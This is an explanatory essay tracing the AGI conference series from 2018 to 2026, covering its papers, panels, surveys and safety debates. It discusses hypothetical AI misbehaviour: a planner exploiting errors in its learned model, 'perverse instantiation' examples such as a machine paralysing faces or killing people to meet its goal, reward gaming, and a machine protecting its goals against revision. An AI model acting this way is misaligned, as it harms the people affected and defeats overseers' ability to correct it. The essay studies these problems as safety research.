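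This is close to the hybrid that Harrigan had expected in New York. A new query should need no new training, because OpenCog handles the arrangement of objects. But OpenCog can reason only about what the network detects, so it can't find the frame if the network misses the dog or has no class for dogs. Single models have since become much better at this kind of judgement, as GPT-6 Astra's scores on relative position in *FlowBench* suggest, so the task is no longer a strong argument for a separate reasoning system.

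The other paper, Özkural's *The Foundations of Deep Learning with a Path Towards General Intelligence* (2018), addressed the larger question of how to get from deep learning to general intelligence. Its references include work on applying deep learning to data without a regular grid, one of the gaps Rohrer had described in 2016. They also include a paper by Everitt, Hutter and a colleague on optimisation under the "universal distribution", the preference for short programs that AIXI also uses. Others treat the brain as a system that infers the probable causes of what it senses, and Parr, the keynote speaker, co-wrote one of these.

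*Vision System for AGI* (Potapov, Rodionov and colleagues, 2018) is a borderline case. It set out formally what perception has to do in a general system, and found existing models insufficient, both generative models and discriminative ones, which go straight from an image to a label. Deep learning accounts for two of the 29 papers, or three with this one, the same as in Melbourne.

Judging mainly by their titles, two papers are clearly about safety or ethics. Nadisha-Marie Aliman and Leon Kester wrote about safety measures for "self-aware" systems, and Andrej Dameski wrote about an ethical framework for AI entities. Anton Kolonin's paper on empathy-driven AI is arguably a third. The AGI Conference schedule lists all three as posters, and the poster session lasted one hour. None of the 19 talks was mainly about safety, although the Melbourne conference had included a session devoted to safety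 and philosophy.

### The public programme and the AI race

Most of the discussion of risk took place in side events. GoodAI organised the Future of AI track, which was for a wider audience, and two panels, one on investment and innovation policy and the other on the AI race and its effects on society. The preface to the proceedings also lists a symposium on AI safety and societal impacts, which seems to have overlapped with the second panel.

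Much of the public track was about how to build AGI. Olga Afanasjeva, GoodAI's chief operating officer, described Saturday's programme to Velinger (2018) in *Prague meeting brings together top researchers in artificial intelligence*. Irina Higgins of DeepMind spoke about using neuroscience to design AI, and Kenneth Stanley of Uber AI Labs spoke about algorithms modelled on evolution. Stanley thought a system might do better by sometimes exploring without an objective, the way people solve problems in the shower. On safety, Afanasjeva favoured testing AIs in a closed environment and fitting them with emergency shutdown buttons, but she thought teaching them human values was more important.

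Jan Romportl of the Czech company AI Startup Incubator was blunter at a press briefing. According to *Světoví experti se v Praze budou zabývat bezpečností samostatně uvažující umělé inteligence*, a report in the Czech technical weekly Technický týdeník, Romportl said that intelligence and values are completely independent, so nobody can guarantee that a general AI will be friendly. Romportl would take the risk anyway, arguing that AGI may be the only way for humanity to solve problems that threaten its existence. That argument supports building AGI eventually but gives little reason to hurry.

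GoodAI's competition "Solving the AI Race", which ran from January to May 2018, asked for ways to avoid two dangers: developers might neglect safety in their haste to finish first, and a small group might keep the benefits. Cheeseman had raised much the same problem in Melbourne. Rosa (2018) reports in *Solving the AI Race finalists* that 194 people from 41 countries registered and the competition drew 59 entries. GoodAI's staff read them all and made an anonymous shortlist for five judges. GoodAI's *$15,000 of prizes for Solving the AI Race finalists* lists the judges, including Rosa and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who also sat on the AGI-18 programme committee. The judges scored entries on likely impact, feasibility, acceptability to the people involved, ethics, and novelty.

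Three winners received $3,000 each and three runners-up $2,000. The entries in GoodAI's *Round results* approach the race at quite different levels:

| Entrants | Prize | Subject of the entry |
|---|---|---|
| Kesavan Athimoolam | $3,000 | Reducing the problems that come with a race |
| Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger | $3,000 | A classification of global solutions to the AI safety problem |
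| Ehrik Aldana | $3,000 | A theory of how countries might coordinate |
| David Klimek | $2,000 | A framework for managing the risks as AGI emerges |
| Gordon Worley | $2,000 | Self-regulation as a way to avoid races |
| Morris Stuttard and Anastasia Slabukho | $2,000 | A guild of AI engineers |

Aldana's theory concerns what each side believes it would gain or lose. These beliefs matter because a country that expects to win a race has less reason to agree to stop it. A guild or a system of self-regulation would work through developers and not have to wait for governments, but rivals would need to join. The judges concluded that no entry was a complete and robust solution to all the dangers of a race. Rosa said the next round would probably include more concrete measures of success and test whether solutions were robust.

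### Whether to publish dangerous research

GoodAI invited the prizewinners to Friday's panel on the AI race. Near the end, someone in the audience asked what a scientist should do after discovering how to build an AGI that was evil or useful only for harm. Futurism's *Should Evil AI Research Be Published?* records five answers.

Siegelmann said to publish at once, because other people might find good uses for the work. She had told Futurism earlier that no technology is evil, although people may misuse it. The questioner then ruled out her answer by adding that no good could ever come of the AGI. Irakli Beridze, who headed a United Nations centre on AI and robotics, said not to publish. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk agreed, and said that scientists must consider their impact. Turchin compared the AGI to a grenade, which nobody should give to a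 small child but a trained soldier might be trusted with. Tak Lo, a partner at the investment firm Zeroth.ai, offered to buy the AGI. The audience laughed, although sale to a private company is one of the likelier outcomes for a valuable discovery.

The extra condition made the question much easier. Real researchers seldom know that a result can only do harm, and Siegelmann's answer makes more sense when they don't. Turchin's answer was the most practical because it allowed for something between publishing everything and telling nobody.

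### Gordon Worley's field report

Worley, the runner-up who had written about self-regulation, is a safety researcher who attended the AGI talks as well as the panel. His *HLAI 2018 Field Report* (Worley, 2018) gives one participant's impressions, mostly from conversations. He wrote that nearly everyone at the conference agreed that deep learning in its current form lacked some key ingredients for AGI. This reassured him, because it meant that AGI was further away than the successes of deep learning made it seem. He did not name the ingredients because he was worried about giving someone a dangerous idea.

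The agreement was weaker evidence than Worley took it to be. The AGI series had developed around other methods, and researchers who expected deep learning to be enough had less reason to attend. The phrase "in its current form" is also imprecise, because the language models that have since closed many of the gaps Rohrer listed are deep networks too, though far larger than those of 2018.

Worley's observations about safety are harder to dismiss, because he reports many similar conversations. Most of the researchers he met thought that safety called for the normal caution of any engineering discipline. He thought this was partly because they had not reflected deeply and partly because it is hard to accept an idea that would interrupt one's life's work. A critic might reply that the researchers had thought about it and reached a different conclusion. One researcher, however, seemed to face a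 problem that the panel had treated as a thought experiment. After learning what Worley did, this researcher told him about an idea that might move AI in a dangerous direction and asked whether to publish it, keep it secret or do something else. Worley suggested contacting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

These conversations led Worley to propose that safety researchers go to conferences like this one and get to know the people building AI. He also proposed that a trusted organisation offer a standard place to take dangerous ideas, and suggested the institute or Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

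In the comments, readers questioned the second proposal. One, who wrote a newsletter on AI alignment, asked what would count as dangerous. The reader argued that it could not be everything that advances general AI more than safety, since that describes almost all AI research, much of which could do enormous good. Worley replied that the service was for researchers who were worried about their own ideas. Another reader asked what would happen after a researcher got in touch. Worley wasn't sure, but said the researcher might publish without certain details, keep the idea secret, or destroy it. He thought that much of the value lay in having someone to talk to. His answer to the first objection is reasonable, but his answer to the second is weak, because a researcher has little reason to share an idea without knowing what the organisation will do with it.

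A commenter also objected that an outside consultant cannot add safety to a finished machine, and repeated the AI researcher Stuart Russell's point that nobody treats "building bridges that don't fall down" as a separate field from building bridges. Worley answered that few people in Prague were building anything like a bridge, and that most were doing something closer to research on mortar, which affects a bridge's safety but is hard to assess until someone uses it in a structure.

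Rosa also replied. He agreed that many AGI researchers partly or completely ignore safety, but he had found in recent years that it was possible to "turn" them. He thought they usually hadn't spent enough time on the subject, and that once they learned more they quickly saw how things could go wrong, though not all of them did. The concession is notable because Rosa heads a company that builds general AI. His explanation is also more hopeful than Worley's, since it is easier to fill a gap in someone's knowledge than to change their life's work.

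### How soon attendees expected human-level AI

GoodAI and SingularityNET also ran an online poll of attendees. The World Economic Forum's article reports that 37 per cent expected human-level AI within ten years, 28 per cent thought it would take 20 years, and 2 per cent thought it would never exist. Future Timeline's *Human-level artificial intelligence could be achieved "within five to ten years"* (2018) instead reports that nearly 40 per cent expected it in five to ten years. Afanasjeva gave the same range in her interview with Velinger, putting the figure midway through the conference at over 40 per cent.

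This difference matters because the three published figures add up to only 67 per cent. If the 37 per cent were everyone who said ten years or less, the median answer was probably between 2028 and 2038. If they were only those who said five to ten, some of the missing third may have expected AGI even sooner. Either way, at least 65 per cent expected it within 20 years.

The published results omit the exact question and the number of respondents, and GoodAI's *Shaping a global survey on AGI* (2018) calls the poll a practice survey. The respondents were also self-selected, since they had chosen to attend a conference on human-level AI and then to answer a survey from two companies trying to build it.

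The speakers disagreed more than the headline figure suggests. Beridze saw no sign that AGI was near and thought it might never come, Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it possible within 50 years, and Rosa said it could happen "any day". In a light-hearted round on the last day, Mikolov guessed 50 years, Stanley guessed between 20 and 2,000, and Goertzel named 8 December 2026, his sixtieth birthday.

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) gives better evidence that the attendees were unusual. The researchers surveyed randomly chosen attendees at HLAI and at two large mainstream conferences, ICML and IJCAI, that summer, asking when AI would be able to do given shares of the tasks people are paid to do. Across all three conferences, the median respondent gave a 50 per cent chance that a single, broadly capable system could do 90 per cent of those tasks within 32.5 years.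 The HLAI attendees gave earlier dates with less uncertainty, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for job, region and gender. Only 45 HLAI attendees completed the survey. The paper gives their completion rate as 50.6 per cent, but it also reports 120 invitations, which would make the rate 37.5 per cent. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that people from AGI meetings also gave the shortest forecasts in a 2012 survey.

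They also report the results of a survey Walsh published in 2018, which asked when machines would have a 50 per cent chance of reaching roughly human-level intelligence. The median answer was 2065 among authors from two AI conferences, 2061 among a group of engineering fellows and robotics authors, and 2039 among online readers of an article about a poker-playing program. The Prague poll's median, probably no later than 2038, was closer to the readers' median than to either expert group's. The comparison is rough because Walsh attached a probability to the date and the Prague poll may not have.

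## The Shenzhen meeting of 2019 and what followed

AGI-19 ran from 6 to 9 August 2019 in Shenzhen. It had no partner conferences, but the AGI Society again scheduled it just before IJCAI, which met in nearby Macau. It received 30 submissions, the fewest of the four meetings. The 2019 volume of *Artificial General Intelligence* contains 16 full papers and five posters. The acceptance rate of 70 per cent was almost the same as in Melbourne.

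The community's own projects took up much of the programme. The AGI Conference schedule gives the whole first day to tutorials and workshops on OpenCog and NARS. AGI Society's *Sponsors* lists SingularityNET, Singularity Studio, Hanson Robotics and the OpenCog Foundation, along with the publisher Springer Nature. Several of these were Goertzel's ventures or employers, and he co-edited the proceedings and opened the last day. Two speakers from outside this circle, Suzanne Gildert and Geordie Rose of the company Sanctuary AI, dropped out at the last minute because of scheduling conflicts.

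### Planning with a learned model

Two of the three keynote speakers in the main programme worked in industry, building agents that learn. One of them, Harri Valpola, who ran the Finnish company Curious AI, gave a technical talk on a practical weakness of reinforcement learning. Most research had used model-free methods, which rely on trial and error alone. This works in a simulator, where a million failures matter little, but in a factory each failure wastes time and money.

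A model-based agent learns to predict the results of its actions. It can then test many plans against these predictions and carry out only the best. It can also use what it learns about its surroundings from a real trial in other plans. In his abstract for the AGI Conference, Valpola said such methods approach human learning speeds but had been hard to make work with deep networks.

A paper he co-wrote that year, *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019), explains the difficulty. A learned model always contains errors, and some of them lead it to predict a high reward for a plan that would fail. A planner searches for the highest predicted reward, so it tends to find these plans, and a better planner finds them more reliably.

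Their first example is a simulated chemical reactor with three valves. The task was to raise production from 100 to 130 kilomoles an hour without letting the pressure get too high. The team trained a network on about half a million steps of simulated operation and used it to plan 30 hours ahead. The plan moved the valves abruptly. The model predicted that the plan would work, but in the simulated plant the pressure went over the limit.

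The remedy was to penalise unfamiliar plans. The team added noise to records of past operation and trained a second network, a denoising autoencoder, to remove it. This network changes a familiar sequence of events very little and an unfamiliar one a lot, so the size of its correction measures how far a plan strays from experience. The planner then maximises

score = predicted reward − α × (size of the correction)²,

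where α sets how cautious it is. In an invented example with α = 2, a plan with a predicted reward of 100 and a squared correction of 30 scores 40. A more familiar plan with a reward of 80 and a squared correction of 5 scores 70, and wins. In the reactor, the penalised plan reached its targets in about ten hours, much faster than the control system that human engineers had designed.

Boney and colleagues argue that the planner won't learn to fool the second network too, because a denoising network learns which direction leads back towards familiar data, and the planner can follow that direction. Their argument applies to a slightly different calculation from the simpler penalty they used in their experiments. The support for that penalty is experimental, since they found that it worked just as well.

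The team also tested the method on simulated bodies, including a two-legged "half-cheetah" that must run as fast as possible. One powerful type of planner failed completely without the penalty. With the penalty, it averaged 12,796, compared with 10,955 for the planner normally used with the same models. Individual scores varied by almost 3,000 either way, so there is stronger evidence that the penalty prevents complete failure than that it lets this planner outperform the usual one.

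When the agent learned from scratch, it could run well after a couple of attempts, but it stopped improving after about ten and never caught up with the best existing method. The penalty discourages the agent from trying anything new. Boney and colleagues suggest adding deliberate exploration, and point out that caution is useful where a mistake would be dangerous. Valpola told the conference that the company had applied its solution to industrial processes and autonomous mining machines, though the paper, from a few months earlier, describes such uses as work in progress.

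In a second talk, for a general audience, Valpola argued that AI still depended on people for its goals, data and abstractions because nobody had properly combined learning with imagination, by which he meant simulating the world internally. George had made a similar case for causal models in Prague. Today's language models plan without a separate simulator like the one Valpola's company built, although they may have learned something similar internally.

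### Language, bodies and brains

Wei Xu, chief scientist of general AI at Horizon Robotics, gave the other industrial keynote. Xu thought an intelligent machine must learn quickly from two kinds of experience. Interacting with the physical world would give it common sense, and interacting with people would give it language and the knowledge people convey through language. Xu's group was therefore building SocialRobot, a simulated environment for agents to learn in, and ALF, a software framework for designing the agents.

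In one of the reviewed papers, Qiong Huang and Kenji Doya studied a small version of the language problem. Two reinforcement-learning agents tried to meet without knowing each other's location. They could send signals, but the signals had no meaning at first and earned no reward in themselves. Two symbols were enough in theory, yet the agents succeeded only 1 or 2 per cent of the time. With three symbols they succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time and developed three different signalling strategies. Some redundancy seems to make a language much easier to invent, at least for simple agents like these.

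Language models have since learned language and a good deal of common sense mainly from text. This counts against Xu's view that a machine needs to learn them by interacting, though it is weaker evidence about physical skills. It also counts against David Kremelberg's paper, which argued from neuroscience that AGI needs a body. Kremelberg's evidence was about how people develop advanced thought, and a machine might develop it differently.

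The speakers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences based their designs for AI on the brain. Zhongzhi Shi, who gave the opening keynote, described "intelligence science", a joint study of the brain, the mind and AI. He was also working on brain-machine integration, in which a living brain and a computer cooperate as one system. Yi Zeng, who spoke on the last day, went further and proposed to create "conscious living becomings" with bodies and a sense of self. Zeng hoped they would help people understand human nature, and said that the future would depend on how they and humans shaped the world together. This approach to safety is very different from an off switch because it treats the machine as a partner with a say in the outcome.

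### Deep learning in the papers and on the last day

Going by the abstracts, two of the 21 papers are clearly about deep learning. Claes Strannegård and colleagues described a network that starts with no units. It adds units to store new combinations of inputs, adds others that generalise from those, removes the ones it seldom needs, and fine-tunes its connections in the usual way. They wanted a machine to keep learning throughout its life, and the network did better than other models in several of their comparisons.

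The second paper continued the work on hybrids that Alexey Potapov's team had presented in Prague. They joined OpenCog to PyTorch, a standard library for deep learning, and showed how to use the combined framework to rebuild existing systems that answer questions about pictures. Two more papers are borderline. Roman Visotsky and colleagues used written hints about which features matter to help a system learn from fewer examples. They considered the need for many examples an especially serious problem for deep networks. Mohammadreza Alidoust combined neural networks with control theory.

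Arthur Franz also gave an hour-long talk on approximating AIXI efficiently, and Kenshi Miyabe proved a result about AIXI's predictive half. Any sufficiently general predictor that a computer can run will, like AIXI's ideal one, arrive at the right probabilities on typical data, but no computable formula can limit how long this takes. An engineer could therefore know that such a predictor will eventually succeed without knowing when.

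Friday was the "Future of AI" day, which resembled the public track in Prague. Goertzel, Valpola and Zeng gave keynotes, and Hugo Latapie of Cisco spoke by video on going "beyond" deep learning for smarter cities and safer schools. There were half-hour panels on "Deep Learning and AGI" and "AGI in China", and others on biotechnology and applied AGI. The schedule does not list the panellists, and no record of what they said has been found.

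An attendee who ran a video channel called Hardware.ai gave a general summary of the conference in *12th AGI Conference* (2019). The attendee's first lesson was that deep networks are a "local minimum". In optimisation, this is a solution that no small change can improve, although a better one exists elsewhere. The attendee thought deep networks were powerful but inefficient and generalised poorly, so they would probably need a symbolic system on top to reason and coordinate. The attendee allowed that with unlimited computing power they might reach human-level intelligence, because a neural network can approximate any function. But a suitable network may exist without any practical way to find it through training.

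The summary also records that optimists expected systems with limited reasoning within five years and full AGI in 10 to 20. The first forecast was right, but the language models that could do a fair amount of reasoning by 2024 came from the approach the attendee had described as a local minimum.

### Writing down what people want

Valpola's planner exploited errors in a model of the world, while Nadisha-Marie Aliman of Utrecht University and Leon Kester of the Dutch research organisation TNO were concerned that a machine would exploit errors in its goals. In their 2018 poster in Prague, they had recommended machines that can assess their own performance, adjust their behaviour and report both to people, but conceded that such "self-awareness" would not supply the right goals. They took up the problem of goals in their two papers in Shenzhen.

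Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, address "perverse instantiation", in which a machine achieves its stated goal in a way nobody intended. For example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent grins, and one told to make all people happy might kill everyone, because then no one would be unhappy.

They find two mistakes behind such cases. The first is a poor choice of goal. Psychologists have broader measures of well-being that include relationships, meaning and achievement as well as pleasant feelings, and a person with a paralysed face would not score well on them. The second is a utility function that scores only the final state, not how people today would feel about the way the machine reached it. Even with a good measure of well-being, a machine told to make all people flourish might secretly kill most of them until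 the few survivors flourished.

Aliman and Kester propose instead to score the whole change, from the starting point through the action to the outcome, as judged by the people who would live with it. They apply this to a well-known puzzle in population ethics. Suppose one policy leads to 10 billion people with excellent lives and another to 10,000 billion whose lives are barely worth living. Adding up welfare can favour the second, which most people find repugnant. But people living in the huge population might find it repugnant to move to the small one, because nearly everyone would have to disappear. The ranking depends on where a society starts, and a function that scores only outcomes cannot represent that.

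People are bad at predicting how they will feel, so Aliman and Kester propose letting them experience possible futures in virtual reality before judging those futures. Society would then update the utility function as its knowledge and values changed. They call the framework non-normative, meaning that it is a method for working out what a society should want a machine to do, given the society's own aims, and not for deciding what is right.

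The main objection is that the function will always be an approximation, because, as Aliman and Kester admit, nobody can ask people about every possible future. A capable machine that maximises the function will search for outcomes that the function scores wrongly, as the reactor's planner did. Scoring the whole change makes some disasters less likely, but the paper's claim that it "directly alleviates" the problem is too strong. The framework also depends on the judgement of the people consulted, so if a society approved of cruelty, its function would score cruel outcomes highly.

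In *Expected Utilitarianism*, Roff (2020) makes the broader, related criticism that reinforcement learning commits its users to a form of utilitarianism, and that philosophers' old objections to utilitarianism reappear as safety problems, such as machines that game their rewards. Aliman and Kester reject the focus on outcomes alone but keep the maximising, so her criticism still partly applies to them.

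Aliman and Kester later put more weight on updating. In *Moral programming* (2022), they present the framework as a way to describe many moral views in machine-readable form, and insist that any such description could be wrong and must be open to revision. This is a better answer, but regular updates will work only if the designers can also stop the machine from protecting its current goals, the problem that Everitt's group had raised in New York.

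The other Shenzhen paper, *Orthogonality-based disentanglement of responsibilities for ethical intelligent systems* by Aliman, Kester and colleagues, addresses both how to keep control of an advanced system and how to give it the right values. It places the system's problem-solving ability and ethical ability on separate axes, and divides responsibilities between the parties involved accordingly. People would write the values explicitly as "ethical goal functions", and a self-aware system of the kind described in the 2018 poster would follow them.

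This division is useful for accountability, because engineers should not settle a society's values by default. In practice, though, the axes are hard to keep apart. A machine can follow a rule against humiliating people only if it can recognise humiliation, which takes a lot of general understanding. *Moral programming* acknowledges a version of this difficulty when it notes that AI doesn't automatically pick out the morally important events in what it observes. If a system failed for this reason, the engineers and the people who wrote the rule could blame each other's work.

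These two are the only papers in the 2019 volume clearly about safety or ethics. The first was a poster, and the second was a talk in a one-hour session on ethics and philosophy, which it shared with Kremelberg's paper on embodiment.

### The series since 2019

The pandemic moved AGI-20 online in June 2020. According to the AGI Society's *Venue* (2020), the organisers hoped to hold an in-person part in St Petersburg that September. Submissions doubled to 60, and the programme included a session on AGI safety and philosophy and a public day called "Pathways to Beneficial AGI". Goertzel and two colleagues presented a paper on using a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to help a symbolic system learn grammar. The 2021 conference, in Palo Alto, had much better-known speakers. Bengio returned to talk about deep learning that reasons deliberately. François Chollet,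 who created the ARC tests of unfamiliar problems, spoke on what was missing from the search for more general AI, and Marcus spoke on a proper foundation for the field.

The most recent meeting, AGI-26, was scheduled for July 2026 in San Francisco. Invezz's *AGI-26 brings top researchers together to debate future of AI* (2026) describes a programme covering neuroscience, symbolic AI and hybrid approaches, with an emphasis on accountability as systems become more autonomous. AGI Society's *The 19th Annual AGI Conference* advertises discussion of how to guide AGI systems "both cognitively and ethically", but does not mention language models, even though they are now the most capable general systems in wide use. Both pages were published before the conference as publicity, so the speakers may well have given language models more attention than the organisers did.
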